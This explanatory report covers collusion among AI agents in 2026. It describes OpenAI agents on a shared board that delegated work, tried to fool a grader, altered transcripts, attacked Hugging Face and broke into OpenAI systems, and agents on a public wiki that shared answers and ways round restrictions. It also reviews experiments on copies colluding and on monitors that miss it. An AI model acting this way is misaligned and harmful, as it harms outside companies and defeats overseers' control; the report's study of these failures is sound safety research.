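The first major organizer appeared about ten hours after the board began. It had the same task as the board's founder but could use much more computing before it had to submit an answer. The founder gave it notes on the research so far. The new agent reasoned that it should delegate the work, and it sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. While it was active, it sent about one in ten of the assignments on the board.

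Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this organizer, which no human had put in charge. The other agents may have treated its messages as instructions because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings, but the investigators could not examine the training.

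The organizer also appointed recruiters from among the agents with plenty of budget left. The recruiters looked for agents that were about to run out and persuaded them to carry out risky experiments.

Agents developed rules for shared work, such as asking others to hold off or vetoing a plan, but did not always follow them well. One agent announced a risky step, waited about forty seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied. After another agent accidentally posted under a different agent's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages so that others could check who had sent them.

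### Why agents sacrificed their own tasks

Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to work out the expected answer to any task. They had read a paper about the test and believed that the program grading them would also check how they had found the answer, so they spent days trying to fool that check. They called an agent that had already seen its answer "poisoned", because they thought the record of its work would show that it had. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents found their answers, and they could have got full marks by submitting the ones they had.

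Some of these efforts required experiments that could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing. One agent agreed to a test that might crash it permanently, announced that it was starting and never posted again. Others then warned against repeating the test. Another agent promised to run an experiment but tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter urged it to keep its word, arguing that the agent was already poisoned and that the result would "save hundreds". The agent reasoned that fairness required it to go ahead, and it probably ran the experiment.

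Many volunteers had little to lose, because they were nearly out of budget or believed they could no longer pass. Some agents put their own task first. For example, the agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt because it might fail its task. But agents often shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and some described this in their reasoning as altruistic. The investigators did not notice any free riding.

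The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period the investigators studied. But they did reach several goals that the investigators thought a single agent of similar ability would have been unlikely to reach.

### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped it held records of earlier attempts at the test, which might show how the scorer worked. On 11 July, after one agent had found a way in, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join the attack.

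The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. OpenAI emphasises solutions more, and calls the attempt to look them up online "a primary driver" of the incident. The two motives are hard to separate because the same records could have helped with both. The evidence for both is the agents' written reasoning, the text a model produces while deciding what to do. It is useful, but a model's stated reasons may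 not be what caused its behaviour.

Almost every agent that could join the attack did. The investigators identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and over 90% of them took part, although some only briefly. That leaves roughly 170 to 220 attackers that came to the board later.

### Agents that objected

The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part because it recognized the activity as malicious. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the other agent obeyed. These are only examples. OpenAI also quotes agents that "walked away" and mentions some that tried to stop the transfer of private data, but gives no numbers. At most 53 of the 533 early agents stayed out of the attack, and some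 of those may have been busy with other work or out of budget.

The investigators searched more thoroughly for agents that considered telling a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, or records of what each agent did and reasoned, they found between three and six (less than half a percent). None of these agents told a human. One reasoned that reporting was not its task. Others saw no way to reach a human and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. An obvious way to contact staff might have produced a few warnings, but it would not have helped with agents that thought reporting was not their task.

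Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but carried on. One justified this by noting that its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing the same. Another paused because it had not been told to attack a real company. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated the message as authorization and continued.

### How the activity ended

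At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. The investigators suspect that an outside process shut the agents down but do not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Over the next six days, agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. A security alert on 19 July led staff to stop the tests, and the next day they connected their agents to the attack. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model and of models derived from it.

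OpenAI has a system that monitors agents' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company later found that its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This result probably overstates how well the system works, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and in June they had seen agents using a message board and let the test continue.

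### The limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether there had been similar incidents, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, although the investigators say they noted every important removal.

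The researchers could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their transcripts, and they estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. However, agents had altered parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The alterations found were small and obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

Three people had six days to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They could not rule out that it had misled them. The message count is therefore more reliable than the findings about motives and refusals, which depended on the model's interpretation of the transcripts.

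Critics also doubted that the investigation was independent. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, who pointed out that groups like METR rely on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the report, but they stand by their conclusions. Because their findings were damaging to OpenAI, the stronger concern is what the agreed scope left out.

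### A second message board on a public wiki

It did not cover whether agents had colluded elsewhere. On 4 September 2026, four researchers published collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They had found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, mostly on a German-language programming wiki that had received only twenty other edits in the previous decade.

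The agents' task was to look up facts online, usually for five questions in a row. In one example, an agent had almost sixteen minutes for the first question but only about a minute for a later one, so an answer that another agent had already found could help it finish in time. OpenAI wanted the agents to read websites but not write on them, yet they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the task was harmless, so agents can collude without being asked to hack anything.

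The agents first wrote on the wiki on 24 May. A human moderator cleaned up some of their posts on 2 June, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, according to the software developer Simon Willison. When one agent noticed that someone was deleting pages, it made a backup for the others. The posts stopped abruptly on 22 June, a day after the first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI, and resumed only briefly, in a final burst on 1 and 2 July. The researchers infer that OpenAI probably intervened.

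In a statement on 5 September, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written to several websites. The number of agents is less certain. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 different names, but the agents chose their own names, and one agent could have used several. The researchers believe that this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

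The researchers could read only the wiki posts, while Wijk and colleagues could also read the reasoning of the agents they studied, so we know much less about why the wiki agents took part. An agent that found the wiki and decided not to use it would have left no trace there, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate what share refused.

Five days after the wiki report, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described further sites. Volunteers then traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, according to *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026). Most of these had only a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports that OpenAI released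 under a new, voluntary disclosure policy. As of early September, no US law required the company to disclose such incidents.

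## Experiments on what raises and lowers collusion among AI copies

In small games, researchers can vary one condition at a time, such as the number of agents or the strictness of a rule, which they cannot do with the incidents of 2026. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) imitates those incidents most closely. In its experiment, copies of a model had the chance to cheat on a quiz through a shared wiki. The copies could not arrange which page to use, so each had to guess which one the others would choose.

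### Focal points among copies

Suppose two people who cannot communicate each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. If both chose at random, they would have a 1% chance of matching. People do better because many of them pick a focal point, a number that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100. This works only if the same number stands out to both people.

AI models can also coordinate this way. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models, partly on questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer sometimes depended on culture. Models from the same family agreed more often than models from different families. Longer reasoning did not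 help.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often copies of the same model make the same choice. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name a city, a colour, a disease and nine other things. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to avoid matching it. The table shows the share of pairs that gave the same answer.

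| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies gave the same answer more than half the time even when they had no reason to, which means much of their success at matching is habit. But the models also changed their answers to suit the task. They named 1 about 6% of the time when any positive number would do, and 79% of the time when they had to match. When Ballestero and colleagues told the models that their partner was a copy, agreement on the matching task rose by less than two percentage points.

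Their similarity also makes it hard for copies to give different answers when they try to. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced agreement, but copies still matched more often than people did. Copies differed most when the researchers had each one list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, which cut agreement to 12%.

### A quiz with a forbidden shortcut

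In the game by Tan and colleagues, copies of a model take the same four-question quiz at the same time. Each question asks what share of workers in a US state have construction jobs. The researchers made up the answers at random, so no copy could have learned them in training. Each copy has private notes with two of the four answers. In every round, half of the copies have the answer and the other half need it.

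The copies share only a wiki. In each round, a copy can add text to one page, then read one page, and then it must answer. The wiki has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can open a page only by typing its exact title. The instructions forbid sharing answers with other agents or using theirs. The instructions also state that anyone taking the quiz can edit the wiki, but not that the other agents are copies of the same model.

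In one game with four copies, two posted the answer for Kansas on a page whose title restated the question. A third typed the same title, read the answer and used it. The fourth looked under "Kansas", found nothing and guessed.

A copy has one chance to collude each time it lacks an answer. The collusion rate is the share of these chances in which the copy answers correctly after reading a page where another copy had written the answer. The researchers did not use the share of games with any collusion because larger games have more chances to collude. With 16 copies of one model, that share was already 99%.

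The game reproduces one step of the real incidents, finding a shared place without arranging it. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reports that three of OpenAI's agents separately created wiki pages starting with a label they could construct from their task. But those agents could also browse lists of pages and write to each other. The quiz is a single artificial task that ends after four rounds, and the copies have no long-term aims, so it cannot show whether copies would keep up a plan for days or take risks for one another.

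### More copies, more collusion

Tan and colleagues ran five models in groups of 2 to 128 copies under the rule against sharing. Every model colluded more in its largest group than in pairs.

| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 58% | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 73% | 93% |
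| Average | 17% | 39% | 56% |

Much of the rise follows from probability. Suppose each copy that has the answer has a 20% chance of posting it under the title that a given reader opens. If eight copies have the answer, the reader finds it 83% of the time (1 − 0.8^8), because one matching page is enough. Real rates rise more slowly, since some readers type titles that hardly anyone else would choose. When the researchers allowed for this, they could predict the collusion rate in groups of 4, 8 and 16 from results for pairs alone, usually to within about two percentage points.

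The models differed mainly in how readily they broke the rule against posting answers. Qwen3-32B posted the answers it had in 3 to 7% of rounds, while the smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 86 to 90%. Copies of Qwen3-8B that found an answer almost always used it. In a comparison of 14 models with 16 copies each, models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning colluded no more than the others.

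We know less about how strong models behave in large groups. Nearly all groups of more than 16 copies consisted of open models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The exception was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Without the rule, its collusion rate rose from 43% with 16 copies to about 63% with 64.

Larger groups can also collude less if the aim needs everyone's help. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues had AI agents set prices for competing sellers. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. A single seller can spoil the arrangement for all the others by cutting its price. Sharing answers doesn't need everyone's help, because one copy's post can help every reader who finds it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025)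 found that adding agents in a simple coordination game changed the group's biases unevenly, and differently for each model.

### Following what others did

In groups of 32 or more copies, four of the five models in the quiz colluded more than their behaviour in pairs predicted. This was partly because copies responded to what they could see others had done.

The effect was clearest in Gemma copies that read a page in the first round and had an answer to share only in the second. They posted their answer 38% of the time after reading a page with 16 to 31 notes, and 68% of the time after reading one with 32 to 63. To test whether the page was the cause, Tan and colleagues copied real pages from 64-copy games and placed them where pairs of Gemma copies would look. The pairs' posting rate rose from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the large groups.

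The planted answers raised posting to 42% when they included the answer the copy had needed, and to 65% when they concerned another state, so these copies do not seem to have been returning a favour. The researchers conclude that Gemma took posting to be the norm on the wiki. The wording also mattered, because the same values planted as bare numbers did not raise posting.

Precedent affected Qwen3-8B differently. In pairs, 23 of the 72 copies that read a page with only their own note on it later stopped using the wiki and guessed, while none of the 28 that had seen another copy's note did so. In a group of 128, almost every page that a copy opened had notes from others, and only about 1% of copies stopped using the wiki and guessed. But copies do not always follow the example of others. Qwen3-14B's copies became less likely to post as the group grew, and the researchers do not know why.

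Experiments on opinions suggest that this kind of influence does not fade in large groups. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three models in groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly as the groups got larger. If precedent works this way in real deployments, deleting early posts could slow the spread of a precedent, but the same page titles would still seem obvious to the copies.

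### Telling copies not to share

Tan and colleagues also ran 14 models in groups of 16, with and without the sentence that forbids sharing. This rule lowered collusion by 7 to 55 percentage points in eight models and made no clear difference in four. Even with the rule, Gemma 3 27B colluded in 73% of opportunities and Qwen3-8B in 62% (a little more than in the earlier run shown in the table).

The other two models colluded more with the rule than without it. Gemma's rate was 73% with the rule and 62% without, and gpt-oss-120B's was 32% with the rule and 27% without. A rule against sharing may give a model the idea of sharing, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

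The rule worked best on Claude Opus 4.6, whose collusion rate fell from 55% to zero. The rule bans both sharing answers and using shared ones, so the researchers tested each ban separately on pairs of copies. With only the ban on sharing, copies of Opus never posted answers. With only the ban on using, they posted 57% of their answers and colluded in 5% of the chances they had. With neither ban, they colluded in 25%, but nothing in the instructions then made sharing wrong, and a copy could reasonably see it as teamwork.

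Two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, almost never colluded with or without the rule. They rarely used the wiki, so we cannot infer from their low rates whether they would obey a ban in a task that required them to use a shared service.

Experiments on pricing also give mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the instructions did not reduce collusion between pairs of sellers, but outside enforcement did. A developer would therefore have to test a written rule on the specific model and task before relying on it.

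### Mixing different models

Slaveholders tried to buy people who spoke different languages. Similarly, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining agents built on different models, because copies of one model are more likely to settle on the same focal point.

Tan and colleagues tested this by putting Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B on one wiki. The two models tended to choose different titles. After the name of the state, Qwen most often wrote "construction occupation share" (51% of its choices), which Gemma never used. Gemma wrote "Construction Employment Share" 76% of the time, compared with 3% for Qwen.

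The researchers used these habits to calculate how often two copies would pick the same title. If a model chooses title t with probability p(t), two of its copies both choose t with probability p(t)². Adding this up over all titles gives 0.30 for two Qwen copies and 0.64 for two Gemma copies. For one Qwen copy and one Gemma copy, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each title and adding up the products gives only 0.054.

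If a share x of the group is Gemma, two copies picked at random choose the same title with probability

f(x) = (1 − x)² × 0.30 + 2x(1 − x) × 0.054 + x² × 0.64.

In an even mix (x = 1/2), a quarter of pairs are both Qwen, a quarter are both Gemma and half are one of each, so the result is 0.075 + 0.027 + 0.160 = 0.262. The average of the two models on their own is 0.47. In real games with four copies of each model, the researchers measured 0.264.

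Mixing the two models therefore cut title matches by almost half, but it reduced collusion much less. With eight copies of each model, the collusion rate was 60%, compared with an average of 66% for 16 copies of either model alone. A copy needed only one matching page, and it could usually find one written by another copy of the same model. The mixed group behaved like two smaller groups sharing a wiki. In games with four copies of each model, Qwen copies took 40% of their chances to collude and Gemma copies took 50%, close to the 37% and 52% in games with four copies of just one model.

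Mixing three models helped more than mixing two. Groups of 16 made up of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma colluded 9 to 16 points less than the average of the three models alone. But the choice of model mattered at least as much as variety. Sixteen copies of Qwen3-8B colluded slightly less than the even mix of Qwen3-8B and Gemma, so a developer worried about Gemma could have done as well by replacing every copy of it with Qwen3-8B.

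Lee found the same in markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies. When all four sellers ran on Claude, they made 79% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn. The figure was 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and zero for GPT. Mixed markets as a whole did not collude significantly less than uniform ones, and only the market with one seller from each company fell clearly below the average. Adding Gemini increased collusion because it opened with high prices that the others could follow.

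Some differences between agents reduce collusion more than others. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, prices stayed 21% above the competitive level, almost as high as with two identical agents. The markup fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one agent had less information about its rival's past prices.

Mixing may also become less effective as models get better at predicting what others will do. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) that separately developed agents struggled to coordinate even in simple tasks, partly because they reasoned poorly about what a partner believed. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) disputes this, noting that the result came from older models such as GPT-5.2.

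### A private channel

Copies that can write to each other directly do not need to guess a meeting place. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two agents in a larger team a private channel. The teams scheduled meetings, divided up software tasks or moved patients between hospitals. Each agent was instructed to help the whole team, and in the main test nobody told the pair to favour themselves.

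The researchers measured each agent's regret, meaning how much more it could have scored by changing only its own choice. The pair's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. If the other agents each missed out on three points and each member of the pair missed out on one, the pair's advantage would be two.

With the private channel, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models. Another AI model graded the messages for signs of collusion, and its scores rose clearly in only two of the 19. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their own combined score, each measure rose in 15 models.

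Nakamura and colleagues call the first result unprompted collusion, but the count of 11 is weak evidence because it includes any rise, however small. If the channel had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, 11 or more of the 19 models would show a rise about a third of the time, and 15 or more would do so about 1% of the time. In one message the researchers print as an example of this collusion, an agent tells the other which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, which looks like ordinary teamwork. A second channel also lets the pair exchange more information, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot fully separate this benefit from the effect of secrecy.

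The experiment gives better evidence about monitoring. Some agents used their messages to plan collusion but then often made choices that did not favour the pair. Others gained an advantage without writing anything suspicious. A monitor that reads only messages would raise false alarms about the first group and miss the second. Even so, auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion.

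*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) reports a related experiment in which agents playing a bluffing card game could accept or refuse a private channel described as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted every time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but when a neutral description left out the unfairness, Qwen accepted 58% of the time and Claude every time. Claude also refused fair tools that every player could use, so its refusals of the secret channel may have had little to do with fairness. One agent's refusal could still prevent another from colluding. GPT-4.1 always accepted the channel, but only 30% of its offers led to a working alliance because it often chose Claude as its partner.

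### Limited networks and false messages

Developers could also let agents talk but limit who hears whom. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, tested this with four agents, each running on a different model, in a game called the Stag Hunt. Each agent sends a one-word message, then chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each earns ten points. An agent that chooses the hare always earns three, but any agent that chose the stag then earns nothing. Working together breaks no rule, so the game tests coordination in general.

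When every agent could see every message, all four cooperated by choosing the stag in 70% of rounds. The rate was 5% in a ring, where each agent saw only its two neighbours' messages, and zero in a star, where three agents could see only the fourth's messages. The agents in the ring and star knew about these limits. When the researchers imposed the same limits without mentioning them, cooperation was 100% in the ring and 80% in the star.

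El Mir and colleagues suggest that agents who knew about the limits worried about what the unseen players might do. However, the version that did not mention the limits also left out the number of players. Leaving out that number may itself have raised cooperation, because cooperation rose from 70% to 100% even when every agent could see every message. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the difference came from knowing about the limits.

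One of the four agents was set up to always announce "stag" and then choose the hare, which made it impossible for all four to succeed. The other agents chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round, but only 43% of the time in the second, after they had seen the betrayal.

False messages did less damage in the quiz, where a copy needs only one honest note. In groups of 16 copies, Tan and colleagues planted wrong answers on the pages that copies read most. Readers running on Qwen3-8B used the right answer 34% of the time when one other copy had posted it beside the planted one, and 89% of the time when three or more had. Planted errors could therefore disrupt a small group, but in a larger group more copies would post the right answer, and their posts would outnumber the errors.

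## Where the comparison with AI agents holds and where it fails

In 2026 AI agents got past restrictions on communication in ways that recall how enslaved people did. Anyone who draws a lesson from this likeness is arguing by analogy, and the argument has four premises:

1. Isolation leaks when work depends on shared resources.
2. Bans on communication push it out of sight.
3. Fear of betrayal keeps plots small.
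4. Mixing people with different languages and habits makes coordination harder.

If all four premises are true of AI agents, restrictions on communication should make collusion slower and smaller without stopping it. But each premise was true of enslaved people for particular reasons, and it applies to AI agents only where a similar reason does. Pass laws, for example, let some people through because planters needed boatmen.

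### Shared resources

Developers can close or record a channel, which planters could never do with a road or a market. They could give each agent its own copy of a service, or log everything that passes through a shared one. Engineers could also fix the cause of the leak in July 2026. The agents shared a store of software packages, and as Wijk and colleagues understand it, the store's makers had not designed it to keep users' activity separate. An agent that was only supposed to install packages could also create a folder, and it used the folder's name as its message.

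But people can't close a channel they haven't noticed. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents shared a place to save files, although nobody told them it was shared or asked them to collaborate. Some models never saved an intermediate result there and others always did. When agents could see another agent's entry, they read it in 493 of 501 runs. Few people checking instructions for security risks would pick out the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting", but one model coordinated in all 50 runs with that sentence in its instructions and in only one of 50 without it. A second researcher rebuilt the test from a written description and got the same result.

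Logs are useful only if somebody can recognize a plan in them. In 2025 a hacking group had Anthropic's model Claude split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents carried out. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch this. Humans designed the scheme, so it is evidence of a weakness in monitoring, not of what agents would do unprompted.

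The premise therefore holds for AI in a weaker form. A developer can separate agents that share a service only for convenience, though with some drawbacks, but faces much the same problem as the planter when the work requires the open internet or a common body of code. Anderson also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. The copies also used accounts that those agents had created.

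### Hidden communication

Enslaved people who could not worship openly met in the woods, where no owner could listen. AI agents have no such place, because a developer can usually read their messages and the reasoning they write before acting. But what they write is not always complete. Google reported in October 2026 that a model became less open about its shortcuts after training accidentally penalized what it wrote in its reasoning. That finding concerns one model's reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence about messages between agents.

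The July incident is more direct evidence. The agents believed a grader would disqualify them if the record of their work showed they had seen the answer. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied were clearly interested in altering that record. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so expecting one was enough to make agents look for ways to hide what they had done.

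The investigators found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by humans. When a scanner rejected files containing a stolen password-like code, one agent planned to disguise the code. Another labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's software as temporary "diagnostics".

Enslaved people hid because they feared a whipping and knew who might catch them. The agents seem to have worked around whatever blocked their next step. Training could also teach a model to hide without fear. If developers penalize only the collusion that a grader notices, training will favour versions of the model that collude unnoticed. Anderson warns that this can happen when developers add AI graders to catch bad behaviour. So the premise holds for agents too, but for a different reason. Developers can reduce the problem by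 reading a channel without penalizing what agents write there, much as an owner who allowed religious services in the yard could send someone to listen.

### Betrayal among copies

Nat Turner's group stayed small because its members expected someone in a larger group to talk. If each of n people independently informs with probability p, the group keeps its secret with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls quickly as n grows. But copies of one model may not decide independently. If they all reason alike, either every copy informs or none does, and the group keeps its secret with probability 1 − p at any size. If p is 1%, that probability is 99% for two copies or 1,200.

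Real copies fall somewhere between deciding identically and deciding independently, because they have different tasks, read different messages and behave partly at random. Suppose 1,200 copies face 20 kinds of situation, and all copies in the same situation decide alike. They then make only 20 independent decisions. If each decision has a 99% chance of keeping the secret, all 20 keep it with a probability of 82% (0.99^20), while 1,200 people deciding independently would have practically no chance of keeping it.

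How alike copies are depends on the model. Ballestero and colleagues asked models to give an answer that another copy would not give. Copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 did so only 11% of the time. But these were short questions about cities and colours, and copies that answer them differently might still all make the same decision about whether to report a crime.

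#### Did the agents that objected matter?

In July 2026 a few agents objected to the attack or to parts of it, so copies of the same model in similar situations did not always decide alike. But the investigators found no agent that told a human. If about 1,200 agents had decided independently, each with even a 1% chance of telling a human, the chance that none would have done so was about 1 in 170,000. Either each agent's chance was far below 1% or their decisions were linked, and we cannot tell which from the count alone.

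Objecting to a plan is also different from exposing it. In Charleston in 1822, George Wilson begged his friend to give up the planned revolt, then reported it to his owner. The agent that vetoed an email to a dataset's owner raised its objection only with the other agents, and the attack continued.

Anderson suggests that the agents on the board were unusual. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so those that found it may have been less inclined to report it than other copies. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started never joined. Some of them might have reported the board if they had found it, but nobody has tested this.

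The agents also showed little sign of fearing informers, since they posted their discoveries where any other agent could read them. Wijk and colleagues mention one agent that considered keeping a method to itself, apparently because humans might notice if many agents used it, but its reasoning was unclear. The premise that fear of betrayal keeps groups small therefore does not hold for the agents in this incident.

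#### Can developers create informers?

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes adding agents that earn rewards for reporting collusion. Some would work alongside the other agents and draw on a pool of bounties, while "shadow agents" would only watch. They would not need to be certain, because even a rough warning could lead to an audit and make collusion riskier. This would deter only agents that expected to lose something in an audit. It might also be less effective against agents that can recognize one another. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found that some models can identify a willing partner through hints in a public channel, and that monitors often miss these hints.

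Setting agents against each other has risks too. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude agents to convert the same code into different programming languages. Some tried to shut down their rivals and sabotaged them with malware that copied itself. A bounty for informing might not have the same effect, since those agents had incompatible instructions, but developers would need to check this.

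Linked decisions among copies can also help developers. If the model is strongly inclined to report collusion, even two copies that decide alike will probably be unable to keep a secret. A developer can measure that inclination by testing single copies before running thousands, provided that the copies behave in the test as they would at work. Slaveholders had no such test, because they could not learn from one person what a thousand others would do.

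Copies of an AI agent may act together without communicating if they decide alike. Anderson warns that something in a shared environment, such as a passage in a company's code, could cause every copy that reads it to misbehave at once. People on a hundred plantations could not have risen on the same night without some message or shared signal. Preventing copies from communicating would not stop them from reacting alike to something they all read.

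### Mixing different models

Captives from distant parts of Africa sometimes had no common language when they boarded a ship. But almost any AI model can read a note that another leaves in plain English, because developers train most models on similar collections of human writing. Ballestero and colleagues compared the answers of different models and found that their habits also overlap.

Mixing models still makes it harder for agents to guess where others will look, as the experiments with shared wikis showed. Developers may not need several models for this. Ballestero and colleagues also gave models the personas of real people, described by age, occupation, education and other traits, and the models agreed less. But models with personas were still worse than people at deliberately giving different answers.

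The effect of mixing may also fade once agents have found each other. Enslaved people of different origins developed common languages in the colonies. The agents in July began using shared labels for questions and answers within hours, and a newcomer could learn these by reading the board. Mixing is therefore most useful before agents make contact and of little use once they share a channel.

It may be more important to keep the monitor different from the agents it watches. Planters in Saint-Domingue and Barbados relied on enslaved drivers to control the work gangs, and drivers helped lead the revolts of 1791 and 1816. Anderson recommends always using a different model for the monitor, ideally from a different model family. Otherwise, whatever makes the agents misbehave could affect the monitor the same way. A different model would still share much of the agents' training data, so this reduces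 the risk but doesn't remove it.

### Wants, resets and punishment

Even where the premises hold, developers have options that slaveholders lacked, the most important being to shape a model's goals. Slaveholders attempted something similar when they hoped that Christianity would make enslaved people obedient. Egypt's sultans went further with the Mamluks, boys whom they bought as slaves, trained for years as soldiers and then freed. In 1250 the Mamluks of the recently deceased Sultan al-Salih Ayyub helped to defeat a crusade, but their years of training had not made them loyal to his son and heir. They then killed the heir and took power.

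Developers have far more control over a model than a sultan had over a soldier. They can change the model's weights, test the result on thousands of copies and try again. Claude agents in a simulated business competition lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels, which Anthropic traced partly to training meant to protect Claude from hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training and some business training out of a later model. But the example also shows how easily training can produce an unintended motive. OpenAI likewise believes that its teamwork training helped create the habit of collusion.

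Developers can also reset an agent to an earlier state, with no memory of the plan, whereas other people remembered what an executed rebel had tried to do. In July, however, resets left the agents' messages on the board untouched, and some agents saved notes there to recover later. OpenAI had already erased an earlier board, but agents were communicating again within a day of the tests restarting. Erasing messages does not change a model's weights, so any habit the model learned in training remains. A developer has to clear the shared record and retrain the model, or the next set of copies may behave the same way.

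Anderson adds that repeated clean-ups could favour groups with more persistent and ambitious goals, since such groups are the most likely to survive. This is speculative, because one incident cannot show a trend, and he concedes that the July group kept to the modest goal of getting answers to its test.

That modest goal differs greatly from the goal of enslaved rebels, who usually wanted freedom, which slaveholders could not grant to everyone without ending slavery. In the known incidents, agents mostly wanted to complete tasks or get better scores. Many of the agents in July had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. A developer could remove much of the motive, and lose little, by fixing or discarding such tasks. More capable agents may collude for other reasons, so this remedy fits the known cases better than future ones.

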